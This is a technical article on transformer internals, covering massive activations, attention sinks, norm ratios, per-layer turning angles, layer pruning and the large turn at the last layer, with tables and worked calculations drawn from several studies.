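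LLaMA2-7B depends on the constant values of its massive activations. When Sun and colleagues (2024) set these activations to zero at one layer, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values left accuracy unchanged. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed what the first feed-forward sublayer of Llama-3-8B adds to BOS. The norm of BOS then stayed at most twice that of other tokens, and the share of heads that gave BOS an average attention weight of at least 0.3 fell from 85% or more to zero.

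This experiment shows that the sinks in Llama-3-8B depend on the large norm, but not that sinks always require one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention exceptions among their own models. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that changing where normalization is placed can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain. They conclude that the two occur together largely because of pre-norm, and that training can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text.

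Giving each head a substitute for the sink can also remove the large values. Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 whose heads had an extra learned key and value, in effect an artificial token to attend to. It performed as well as the standard model without massive activations, and its largest entries grew gradually with depth. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models also let heads divert attention from the text, but the first token still develops a very large norm. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the model still needs a token to supply a constant because the diverted attention adds no learned vector to the output.

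### Norm ratios by model family

Gahtan and colleagues report the largest norm ratio at the first position for 16 models, but they do not say what the norm is divided by. The ratio is 1.00 in a randomly initialized Gemma-3-4B, as would be expected if it compares the first position with the other positions at the same layer. If so, it does not measure how much the first token's norm has grown since the embedding.

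| Model | Largest ratio | Layer of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 309.7 | 2 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 202.7 | 2 of 32 |
| Pythia-410M | 42.1 | 9 of 24 |
| Pythia-1B | 35.3 | 6 of 16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.6 | 5 of 24 |
| Pythia-160M | 18.4 | 4 of 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.0 | 7 of 48 |
| Pythia-70M | 10.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 3.4 to 5.7 | 7 to 22 |
| OLMo 2 (three sizes) | 1.5 to 2.7 | 1 to 9 |

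Model size does not predict the ratio well. The ratio rises and then falls with size across the five Pythia models, and OLMo 2 13B has one of the lowest values in the table. The Qwen3.5 ratios are also low, although Sun and colleagues (2026) found clear massive activations in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so a result may not carry over from one generation of a family to the next. A model with a low ratio at position 0 may still have a very long state at a later period token.

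Output normalization probably explains part of the contrast between Llama and OLMo 2, because it largely prevents a sublayer from adding an update hundreds of times longer for one token than for another. The learned scale can still amplify some coordinates more than others, so tokens whose updates lie mostly in those coordinates can still receive longer updates.

Gahtan and colleagues tested this effect by training Gemma-3 models with 270 million parameters, using three seeds for each design. The ratio reached 1.5 with the standard design and 5.5 without output normalization, though the models predicted text almost equally well. Because the designs differ in only one feature, this comparison is stronger evidence than the contrast between released families. However, the runs were far shorter than normal training, and the fully trained Gemma-3-12B reaches 11 despite its output normalization.

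The ratio of the first token's norm to the other tokens' norms can rise or fall because the other tokens change. In Gemma 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that all tokens start with high norms and that the gap opens because the other tokens shrink. If the other tokens in Llama 3.1 8B grew 8.8-fold, as in Kumar and colleagues' measurements, and the first token's norm stayed constant, a ratio of 310 would fall to about 35 before any late layer cancelled the large values.

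Published factors can also come from different comparisons. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe increases by factors of 1,000 to 10,000 in six models, including Pythia-410M, for which Gahtan and colleagues give a ratio of 42. The larger factors accompany a plot of the first token's norm over depth, so they may compare the token with its own earlier state rather than with other tokens.

### Tokens that stop turning early

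An update of a given size turns a state less when the state's norm is larger. An update that could turn a state of norm 1 by 17.5 degrees can turn a state of norm 42 by at most 0.4 degrees. The first token's state should therefore almost stop turning once its norm has jumped.

Liu and colleagues found such a group in their angle measurements. They treated each token's turning angles, one per layer, as a single vector and looked for the main ways these vectors differ. In Pythia-410M, the tokens formed two clusters, one with 99.6% of them and the other with 0.4%. To interpret the small cluster, they built an idealized path that turns by 90 degrees at the first layer and by 26 degrees at each of the next six, stays still for 16 layers, and turns by 90 degrees at the last. This path lay near the small cluster, and the tokens they checked in that cluster were the first tokens of documents.

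The idealized path stops turning after layer 7, which fits the timing of the growth in norm. To remove the massive activation from Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to switch off what the feed-forward sublayers of layers 1, 6, 7 and 8 add to the first token.

However, first tokens cannot account for the whole cluster. It holds about 8,000 of the two million tokens, but the 4,800 documents have at most 4,800 first tokens. The remaining 3,200 or more may include delimiters with massive activations. In OPT-13B, the small cluster holds 1.3% of tokens, which would be about 26,000 in a sample of the same size, more than five times the number of first tokens. The OPT figure is weaker evidence for a separate path because the two clusters lie very close together in the OPT models and the 1.3% depends on a cutoff that Liu and colleagues chose.

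### How one token distorts an average

Suppose a sequence has 99 tokens of norm 1 and a first token of norm 310. The mean norm is (99 + 310) / 100, or about 4.1, although 99% of the tokens have a norm of 1. The distortion depends on the summary used:

| Summary of the 100 tokens | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 4.1 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square norm | 31 | 1 |
| Median norm | 1 | 1 |

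The mean also depends on the length of the text. With 1,024 tokens instead of 100, it falls to 1.3, so the same model can appear to have different norms on short prompts and long documents.

The first token can make the mean norm overstate or understate how much the other tokens grow. If 100 tokens all have norm 1 and the first jumps to 310 in one layer, the mean rises to 4.1 even though the other 99 haven't changed. If those 99 then grow 8.8-fold while the first stays at 310, the mean rises from 4.1 to 11.8, a factor of only 2.9.

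Averaging the vectors themselves can give two unrelated texts almost the same direction, because both averages mostly contain the same first-token state. If the 99 ordinary states point in unrelated directions, their sum has a norm of about 10, compared with 310 for the first token. Subtracting the mean over all texts removes the shared first-token state completely only when the texts are equally long, because the first token's weight in each average is one divided by the number of tokens.

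The long state also dominates measures of how many directions a set of hidden states occupies. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the largest singular value σ₁ of the matrix of states, which measures how much of their total length lies along one direction, satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + aR

where M is the squared norm of the first state, R is the sum of the others' squared norms, and a, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with the first. In the example M is 96,100 and R is 99, so one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total squared length even if a is zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the resulting drop in the middle layers as compression of the text's representation. But the bound holds however the other 99 states are arranged, so the drop alone does not show that their content has been compressed.

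The first token can distort average turning angles much less than average step sizes because no angle can exceed 180 degrees. One token in 100 can change the mean angle by at most 1.8 degrees, and one in 1,024 by less than 0.2 degrees. Raw and relative step sizes have no such limit, and both can be very large for the first token at the layer where its norm jumps.

### Pooling rules and checks

Leaving out position 0 solves the problem in models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, where only the first token has massive activations. For LLaMA2-7B or Mistral-7B, researchers also have to exclude delimiters with very large norms, or report medians. Dividing each state by its norm before averaging the vectors gives every token equal weight. Gahtan and colleagues used this normalization as one of their controls on effective depth. It cannot be used for a plot of norms because it sets every norm to 1.

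One control used only position 1, the second token, which avoids the long first state but describes a token with almost no preceding text. Another control removed the direction along which the pooled states vary most. This can suppress the first token's influence, but it also removes any other information along that direction.

The most useful details for interpreting a norm plot are whether the tokenizer added BOS, which positions the average includes, how long the texts were, and whether the curve shows a mean or a median. For a similarity plot, it also matters whether the token vectors were normalized before or after averaging. Massive activations typically make a mean norm curve rise suddenly in the first few layers, plateau, and fall sharply in the last few. If the median over the same positions doesn't have this shape, a few tokens are responsible for it.

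## Turning angles in the first and middle layers

Average turning angles are a better guide than average norms to what layers do to ordinary tokens, because a few hidden states with very large norms can dominate the average norm but have little effect on the average angle. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models that Liu and colleagues tested, the first layer turns the hidden state by close to 90 degrees. Most middle layers turn it by much smaller angles, which are similar across layers and tokens.

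The most detailed profile comes from Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Liu and colleagues idealize the path of a typical token as turning by 90 degrees at the first and last layers and by 0.45 radians, about 26 degrees, at each of the 22 layers in between. This idealized path lies near the cluster that contains 99.6% of the tokens. They chose 0.45 to match the shape of the profile, so calculations that use it are approximate. The other Pythia sizes and the Qwen2.5 models have profiles of the same shape, and OPT differs mainly in its last layers.

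### Why the first layer turns the state so far

A layer can turn the state by nearly 90 degrees without erasing the embedding. If the update is orthogonal to the embedding, the tangent of the turning angle equals the relative step, which is the update's length divided by the embedding's length.

| Update length / embedding length | Turn | Growth of the norm | Embedding's share of the squared norm |
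|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 degrees | 1.4 times | 50% |
| 3 | 72 degrees | 3.2 times | 10% |
| 6 | 81 degrees | 6.1 times | 2.7% |
| 12 | 85 degrees | 12 times | 0.7% |

The residual stream turns because the embedding is short and the first update is long. The embedding remains in the sum, but the first update outweighs it. In a pre-norm model, the first layer receives a rescaled copy of the embedding, so the layer's output can be long even when the embedding is short.

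Two observations support this explanation. Liu and colleagues found that the norm also changes a lot at the first layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a cosine near zero between the first layer's update and the embedding in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. An update could also produce a 90-degree turn by cancelling the embedding, but then the cosine would be clearly negative unless the update were many times longer than the embedding.

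Csordás and colleagues take the near-zero cosine as a sign that the first layer mainly brings in context from neighboring tokens. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated vectors with several thousand dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, whatever they encode. In Pythia's parallel layout, the first feed-forward sublayer takes only the token's own embedding as input, so its output is the same wherever the token occurs. That sublayer could cause much of the first turn without adding any context.

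By the same explanation, the first turn should be smaller in Gemma 7B, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found high norms at every token from the start, unless the first update is also unusually long. Liu and colleagues did not test Gemma or any other family that normalizes sublayer outputs, so the evidence for the first-layer turn is limited to several families of similar design.

### How small turns add up

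Twenty-two turns of 26 degrees can take a state far from where it started. Suppose each turn goes in a fresh direction, perpendicular to every direction the state has moved in before. Each turn then multiplies the cosine between the current state and the starting state by cos 0.45, or 0.90. After seven turns the cosine is 0.48 and the state is 61 degrees from its position after layer 1. After all 22 turns,

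0.90^22 ≈ 0.10

and the angle is about 84 degrees. The middle layers together can therefore turn a token almost as far as the first layer does alone.

A profile of turning angles doesn't determine the total turn, which also depends on the direction of each turn. If all 22 turns went the same way around one circle, they would add up to 567 degrees, more than one and a half revolutions. If each turn reversed the one before it, the state would end where it began.

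To keep turning the state by 26 degrees, later layers have to write longer updates or point them partly against the stream. If all updates were equally long and orthogonal to the stream, the turns would shrink as the stream grew, from 45 degrees at the second layer to about 12 degrees at the 24th.

If updates were orthogonal to the state, each turn of 26 degrees would also lengthen the state by 11%, and 22 layers would lengthen it tenfold. Liu and colleagues describe the norms as changing little in the middle layers. If the norm in Pythia-410M grows by less than 11% per layer, the updates must point partly against the state, so each layer removes some of the existing state while adding something new.

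### Turns and the number of layers

The first layer turns the state by a similar angle in Pythia models of different depths, but the average turn of the middle layers falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. The first layer always starts from a bare embedding, so there is no obvious reason for its turn to depend on how many layers follow. The deeper Pythia models are mostly wider too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

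The table extends the inverse rule from Pythia-410M to other depths. The total is calculated as if every turn between the first and last layers went in a new direction.

| Layers | Turn per middle layer | Total turn over the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 52 degrees | 89 degrees |
| 24 | 26 degrees | 84 degrees |
| 48 | 13 degrees | 72 degrees |
| 96 | 6 degrees | 57 degrees |

If turns at different layers are in unrelated directions, the inverse rule implies that deeper models move each token less in total. To keep the total constant, turns would have to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of depth. A 48-layer model would then need turns of 18 degrees to match the 24-layer model, rather than the 13 degrees given by the inverse rule. If the inverse rule is correct, either deeper models do move tokens less or their turns have some direction in common. Measuring the angle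 between the state after layer 1 and the state just before the last layer would distinguish these possibilities.

Another experiment also suggests that deeper models take smaller steps along a similar route. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's states. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model had first done the same computation as the smaller one and then used its extra layers for a new kind, its early layers would have matched the smaller model's layers one for one, and its later layers would have been hard to predict. The experiment tested only one pair of models, both from the same family.

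### Composition, refinement or averaging

Liu and colleagues consider three accounts of what the layers do:

- Composition: each layer builds a more abstract feature from the results of earlier layers. Simple tokens should then stop changing early, and a deeper model should keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new stages after them.
- Smooth refinement: the layers follow a smooth curve in small steps, much as a computer solves a differential equation. More layers mean smaller steps, and neighboring updates should point in similar directions.
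- Ensemble averaging: many layers make noisy estimates of the same overall change, each contributing a small share. More layers mean smaller shares, and the errors partly cancel.

The angle profiles are evidence against composition as the main explanation. Most tokens keep turning through all the middle layers, and these turns are all smaller in models with more layers. Both smooth refinement and ensemble averaging predict this, because each divides a roughly fixed change among the layers.

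To separate these two accounts, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks without attention to imitate a 128-layer teacher network of the same design. The student networks had 6 to 48 layers. In one version, all the teacher's layers had identical weights, which makes its trajectories smooth. In the other, each layer had independent random weights, which makes the trajectories resemble a random walk.

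The two accounts also predict different relations between depth and error. If L layers follow a smooth curve, each step has an error of order 1/L². Independent errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so the total error is of order 1/L^(3/2). The loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, scales with the square of the total error and therefore falls as 1/L³. If the layers instead act as an average, each contributes an error of order 1/L, the total is of order 1/√L, and the loss falls as 1/L.

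The students matched these predictions when training converged. With the smooth teacher, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3, and with the random teacher it stayed near 1. Liu and colleagues then gave the students a more accurate stepping rule, which should help only if the students follow a smooth curve. The exponent rose to about 4 with the smooth teacher and stayed near 1 with the random one.

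Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data to 203 published results for real language models from DeepMind's Chinchilla project. The depth term fell with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they subtracted two layers from the depth to exclude the first and last. Student networks of the random teacher also had even turning angles, an average turn inversely proportional to depth, and neighboring updates at nearly 90 degrees to each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensemble averaging is the likely explanation for most layers.

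The argument is weakest on training time. When the smooth teacher concentrated its probability on a few outputs, its students also had an exponent near 1, because training slowed so much that it did not finish within the computing budget. Language often has such concentrated probabilities, since many next words are easy to guess. A language model could therefore be following a smooth path imperfectly and still have an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they are interested in fully trained models.

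The angles between updates are also inconclusive. They were smaller in students of the smooth teacher than in students of the random one, but still far from zero. Nearly perpendicular updates can also share a small component that adds up over many layers. If 22 updates of equal length all make angles of 87 degrees with one another, the squared length of their sum is about twice what it would be if they were exactly perpendicular. A shared component too small to notice between any two layers would then account for about half of that squared length.

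Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the angle profiles are also compatible with a looser form of composition, in which groups of layers have different functions while the layers within each group average their results. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value and checked whether the model again predicted "Seattle". Restoring states at "Space Needle" recovered the prediction in an earlier group of layers, and restoring the state at "downtown" recovered it in a later group. The example comes from a single model because the five smaller Pythia models gave almost no probability to "Seattle" even without noise.

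More direct tests of composition give mixed results. Csordás and colleagues computed the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, weighting each layer by the size of its effect. This depth did not increase for harder math problems or for questions that required the model to combine more facts. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports limited evidence to the contrary from questions about family relationships. Some larger models reached plausible answers in fewer layers on easier questions, and models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relationships was longer.

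### Uneven steps in Llama and Qwen

The middle layers differ more from one another in Llama 3.1 than in Pythia-410M. Csordás and colleagues measured relative steps on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, the relative step stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is largest in the attention sublayers. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show a similar drop.

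The stream's growth alone cannot cause the sharp drop in the middle layers. Under the square-root law, the relative step would shrink by only about 1% from layer 40 to layer 41. The drop must therefore come from what the layers have learned.

The updates change direction at about the same depth. In Llama 3.1 70B, most updates in the first half, apart from an early stretch, point partly against the stream, while from the middle onward they point partly along it. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them, but they caution that a layer can do both at once and that the cosine measures only the net result.

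The turning angle depends more on the length of the step than on this change of sign. If the relative step falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and the cosine between update and state rises from −0.2 to +0.2, the turning angle falls from 17.4 to 8.1 degrees. If the step halves but the cosine stays at −0.2, the angle still falls to 8.6 degrees.

The measured cosines between neighboring hidden states in Llama 3.1 70B are very high, often close to 1. This is consistent with the inverse rule from Pythia, which predicts a turn of 7.7 degrees, or a cosine of 0.991, for an 80-layer model. The agreement is only a rough check, because a cosine of 0.98 would look almost as high on a plot but corresponds to a turn about 50% larger.

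Qwen 3 has a weaker version of the pattern. Contributions from its later layers drop less than in Llama, particularly in the 14B model, and Qwen3-32B is the only model in the comparison whose early layers are less important than its late ones. The published version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds OLMo 2 and reports for the three families together that layers in the second half contribute much less. OLMo 2 is a valuable addition because it normalizes sublayer outputs. Still, the exceptions in Qwen 3 show that a claim about a whole family may not hold at every size. The evidence for a sharp drop at mid-depth is strongest for Llama 3.1, where three sizes agree.

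The training procedure also affects how much the later layers contribute. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* examines models that start with few layers and gain more in the middle of the stack during training. These models use their depth more effectively than models trained at full depth from the beginning, so weak later layers are not inevitable in transformers.

### Removing layers that turn the state only a little

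A layer that barely turns the state seems a natural candidate for deletion. In 2024, Men and colleagues based a pruning method on this idea, scoring each layer by one minus the cosine between its input and output. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues looked for a block of layers across which the state changed little, removed it, and briefly retrained the model. For some models, they could remove up to half of the layers before scores on question-answering benchmarks fell much. Many researchers took these results as evidence that the middle and later layers are largely redundant.

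Later studies show that the result depends on the task. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chosen with Men and colleagues' measure, then retrained the model on answers the original had written. It kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tasks that required writing a solution or a program. Retraining pruned models specifically on GSM8K did not restore their original accuracy. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

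Shrestha and colleagues removed the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B one at a time. Removing certain layers made math and programming scores collapse, while summaries of news articles stayed about as good as before after most removals. Some early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama made little difference to any task.

To find out whether long answers were the problem, they asked for the results of calculations such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama still substantially lowered its accuracy over 200 such problems. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made unbalanced parentheses much more common in its programs. The essential layers were in different places in different models, and *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise concludes that a layer's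 importance depends on the task, the metric and the model.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested whether the size of a layer's turn indicates its importance. They removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and the original OLMo, a predecessor of OLMo 2, and compared the resulting loss of accuracy over ten datasets with each layer's cosine score. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important. The correlations had magnitudes of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. In a linear fit, the size of the turn accounts for about 21% of the variation in accuracy loss in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

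Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest counterexample. Its cosine score is very low, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% over the ten datasets and brought one science benchmark down to chance level. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the cosine score put layers at the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is a strict measure, since a layer ranked 11th instead of 12th counts as an error. Even so, the score rarely identifies a layer's exact rank, and a random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong only slightly more often, in 96.4% of cases.

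They also prove that a layer can be essential however small its turn. For any set of distinct, labeled texts and any positive score, one can construct a transformer that classifies every text correctly and whose lowest cosine score across layers is exactly that score. Removing the layer with that score makes every answer wrong. The construction works because later layers amplify the small change that this layer makes, while other layers make large changes in coordinates that do not affect the answer. The proof shows only that such a network can exist, but the result for OLMo's layer 16 suggests that trained models can behave similarly.

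A small turn can produce a strong signal for later layers. Suppose a layer turns the state by 5 degrees, entirely toward one new direction, in a model of width 4,096. After normalization, the state has length 64 before the learned scale applies, so its component along the new direction is 64 × sin 5°, or about 5.6. The component along a random direction is typically about 1. A neuron in a later layer that reads the new direction would receive this strong signal even though the cosine between the old and new states is 0.996.

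Experiments that skip layers in Llama 3.1 70B help clarify what the small turns do. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer and measured how much the updates of later layers and the output probabilities changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, but it affected the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an early layer did. When they skipped these late layers only at earlier positions in the text, predictions for later tokens hardly changed. The late layers therefore appear to adjust the current prediction largely independently of each other, which can't be inferred from their small relative steps alone.

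A layer can matter without turning the state. If its update only lengthens the state, its cosine score is zero, but deleting the layer would make the next update turn the state further.

Accuracy after removing a layer is a better guide than cosine similarity to which layers a given task needs, though it is also an imperfect measure of importance because the remaining layers receive inputs unlike those they had in training. When Hinostroza and colleagues used it to choose layers to remove from Llama-3-8B, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, after losing 22% of its layers. Accuracy fell earlier and further when they chose layers by cosine similarity.

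## The large turn at the last layer

In the Pythia and Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues measured, the last layer turns the average token's hidden state about as far as the first layer does, by close to 90 degrees in Pythia-410M. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, report a sharp rise in turning, which they call a jump, at or just before the last layer of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. The size of the turn from the last layer alone is less certain, because common software returns the last hidden state only after the final normalization, which can also turn it.

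### Displacement and jump rate

Shibata and colleagues measure the turn at layer l by its displacement:

Ψ_l = (1 − cos θ_l) / 2

Displacement is 0 if the direction stays the same, 0.5 for a 90-degree turn and 1 for a complete reversal. Liu and colleagues used a middle-layer turn of 0.45 radians (26 degrees) for Pythia-410M, which corresponds to a displacement of about 0.05. Like 1 − cos θ, displacement grows roughly with the square of the angle when the angle is small, so a large last turn stands out more in a plot of displacement than in a plot of angles.

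The jump rate adds up the rises in displacement from layer l to the last layer L, ignores any falls, and multiplies the sum by 100:

ζ_l = 100 × Σ max(0, Ψ_k − Ψ_(k-1)), summed over k = l, …, L

One example is the last four layers of a 30-layer model that Shibata and colleagues trained. The angles here and below correspond to the average displacement and are slightly larger than the average angles.

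| Layer | Displacement | Rise from the layer before | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.0133 | none | 13 degrees |
| 28 | 0.0143 | 0.0010 | 14 degrees |
| 29 | 0.0237 | 0.0094 | 18 degrees |
| 30 | 0.0758 | 0.0521 | 32 degrees |

The jump rate for the last layer alone is 5.21. Starting the sum at layer 29 gives 6.15, and starting it at layer 28 gives 6.25.

The jump rate measures how much the turning increases, not how far the last layer turns the state. A network that turned the state by 60 degrees at every layer would have a jump rate of zero. The same rate can also correspond to different angles, since a rise of 0.10 could be an increase from 0 to 37 degrees or from 26 to 46 degrees.

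### Eight open-weight models

Shibata and colleagues ran 100 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, through eight models and averaged the displacement over tokens. The table lists the models in the order the paper introduces them. The last column is calculated from the paper's rates and gives the smallest last-layer turn consistent with them.

| Model | Layers | ζ_L | ζ_(L-1) | ζ_(L-2) | Smallest last-layer turn |
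|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 20.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 57 degrees |
| Llama-3.2-70B | 80 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 47 degrees |
| Gemma-2B | 18 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 64 degrees |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 0.48 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 45 degrees |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 43 degrees |
| DeepSeek-67B | 95 | 7.16 | 8.48 | 8.87 | 35 degrees |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 7.50 | 9.00 | 9.36 | 36 degrees |
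| LayerSkip-Llama3.2-8B | 32 | 4.62 | 6.64 | 6.94 | 31 degrees |

The DeepSeek-7B row must contain an error. Adding a layer cannot reduce the sum, so the rate cannot fall from 13.6 to 12.7 as more layers are included. The three numbers would be possible in reverse order, so someone may have swapped the columns. The minimum turn of 43 degrees is the same in either order.

Two model names also look wrong, because Meta released no Llama 3.2 text models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. These rows probably describe other models in the Llama 3 series.

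Shibata and colleagues describe the last-layer jump as pronounced in all eight models, but in four of them the jump rate is below 10, their threshold for a large jump. The angles partly support their description, because every last layer turns the state by at least 31 degrees. They found similar profiles on Wikipedia text and school science questions, so the pattern does not depend on the LAMBADA passages.

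Gemma-7B has a last-layer rate of only 0.48, and Shibata and colleagues describe it as a model whose largest jump comes one layer early. But its last two layers both make large turns. Displacement rises by 0.021 at layer 26, by 0.122 at layer 27 and by another 0.005 at layer 28, so the last layer turns the state at least as far as the one before it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has a weaker jump at the third-to-last layer.

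Shibata and colleagues attribute both exceptions to unusual training. Gemma-7B received a growing share of high-quality data towards the end of training, and Phi-2 started from the weights of a smaller model. They did not test either explanation.

Larger models have lower last-layer rates in every family measured at more than one size. The rate falls from 20.6 to 10.1 in Llama, from 13.6 (or 12.7) to 7.16 in DeepSeek, from 11.2 to 10.0 between Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, and from 11.9 to 10.3 between the 1B and 7B versions of the original OLMo. The larger models are also deeper, and some spread the jump over several layers. In the 70B Llama model, for example, the second-to-last layer contributes 5.6 points.

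The jump has been replicated across several model families of similar design. None of these models normalizes the output of its sublayers, so these measurements don't show whether the jump also occurs in OLMo 2, Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, which do. No published work compares the jump rate across seeds. The training data seem to matter little, since a 12-layer model had a rate of 7.24 after training on one web dataset and 7.32 after training on another.

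### The exception in OPT

In OPT, the last layer does not turn the state by a large angle on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last several layers of OPT together do what a single layer does in Pythia and Qwen2.5, but they did not test this. An unusual placement of normalization cannot explain the exception, because nearly all OPT models are pre-norm.

A large turn at the last layer is therefore common in pre-norm transformers but not universal. The claim that turning increases somewhere in the last few layers would also cover Gemma-7B and Phi-2, and perhaps OPT, but it is weaker because it doesn't specify how many layers count as the last few.

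### What the final normalization adds

Researchers usually get hidden states from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which returns the embedding followed by one state per layer. For GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the library's code applies the final normalization before storing the last state. A 24-layer model therefore returns the raw states h_0 to h_23 and the normalized version of h_24. The library's naming does not make this obvious. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user asks whether GPT-2's last state comes from before or after the final normalization.

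Like the normalization inside a layer, the final normalization can turn a vector through its learned scale. For example, a learned scale of (2, 0.5) turns the state (3, 4) to point along (6, 2), 35 degrees from its original direction. This turn has a displacement of 0.089, so it could produce a jump rate of 8.9 even if the last layer did nothing. Four of the eight models in the table have last-layer rates below that.

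The final normalization also resets the norm. Before the learned scale applies, this would make the last layer appear to shrink a state of average norm to less than a third of its length in Pythia-6.9B and to lengthen it fivefold in Llama-3-8B.

Liu and colleagues took their states from this library and do not mention removing the final normalization. The last turn they report in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT therefore probably combines the effects of the last layer and the normalization, as does the large change in norm they report at that layer. The turn in OPT is small, which suggests that neither the last layer nor the final normalization turns the state far in that model, unless the two partly cancel.

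Shibata and colleagues' formula for the output scores uses h_L for the state before the final normalization. The displacements of the models they trained therefore presumably exclude that normalization, yet those models still have last-layer turns of 32 to 43 degrees. The researchers do not explain how they recorded the states of the open-weight models.

The original OLMo is a useful check on those models because its normalization has no learned scale or shift. Its final normalization can therefore turn the state only by removing the mean, which has little effect if the states are almost perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), as Gupta and colleagues found in six of their seven models. Yet the last-layer rates of 11.9 and 10.3 imply turns of at least 40 and 37 degrees in OLMo's two sizes, so the last layer itself must cause nearly all of the jump.

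The two studies seem to disagree about Pythia. With a last-layer rate of 11.2, the last layer of Pythia-1B could turn the state by 90 degrees only if the layer before it turned the state by about 77 degrees. Liu and colleagues found no such turn just before the last layer in any Pythia model; the large turns were at the two ends of the network. The studies used different texts, but the disagreement more likely comes from how they treated the final normalization. If Shibata and colleagues recorded raw states, the normalization could account for the missing part of the turn.

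Quemy (2026) treats the last step of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M as a layer combined with a normalization, and reports the main comparison with and without this step. In Pythia-160M, a linear map accounted for 91% of the variation in the second-to-last step but only 66% in the last step, which includes the nonlinear normalization.

Researchers can easily avoid the problem by recording the last layer's output directly. If they have already saved states from a model with RMSNorm, they can divide each coordinate by the learned scale to recover the direction of h_L exactly, but not its length. With LayerNorm, they must first subtract the learned shift, and the result also lacks the mean of h_L.

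### Why the last layer might turn the state

The model scores each possible next token v by comparing the normalized final state with an output vector w_v:

score(v) = w_v · Norm(h_L)

Before the last layer, a hidden state also has to carry information that later layers use, both at its own position and, through attention, at later positions. Only the output step uses h_L, so the last layer can discard whatever does not help predict the next token and turn the state towards the output vectors of likely tokens.

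Discarding alone can produce a large turn. Suppose only the second coordinate affects the scores, and the state before the last layer is (10, 1). If the layer removes 9 from the first coordinate, the state becomes (1, 1), a turn of 39 degrees. The second coordinate is unchanged, but its ratio to the state's length rises from 0.10 to 0.71. After normalization, the scores are seven times as large, so the model makes the same prediction with much more confidence.

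This could explain a puzzle from an earlier Japanese paper by the same group. In *Transformer LLMの内部挙動改善*, 柴田, 高橋 and colleagues note that the words predicted from successive layers gradually approach the final prediction, but the hidden states still change sharply near the last layer. In the example, the second coordinate favors the same token before and after the turn.

The update at the last layer must also be unusually long. If the raw state turns by 31 degrees, the update has to be at least 0.52 times as long as the state it is added to, and a turn of 57 degrees requires at least 0.84 times. The state's norm has been growing through all the earlier layers, so the last layer probably adds one of the longest updates in the model.

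For the first token of a text, the turn probably has a different cause. In several Qwen models, the last layer helps cancel that token's massive activations, which had almost completely determined its direction. This one token hardly affects the average displacement or the average angle.

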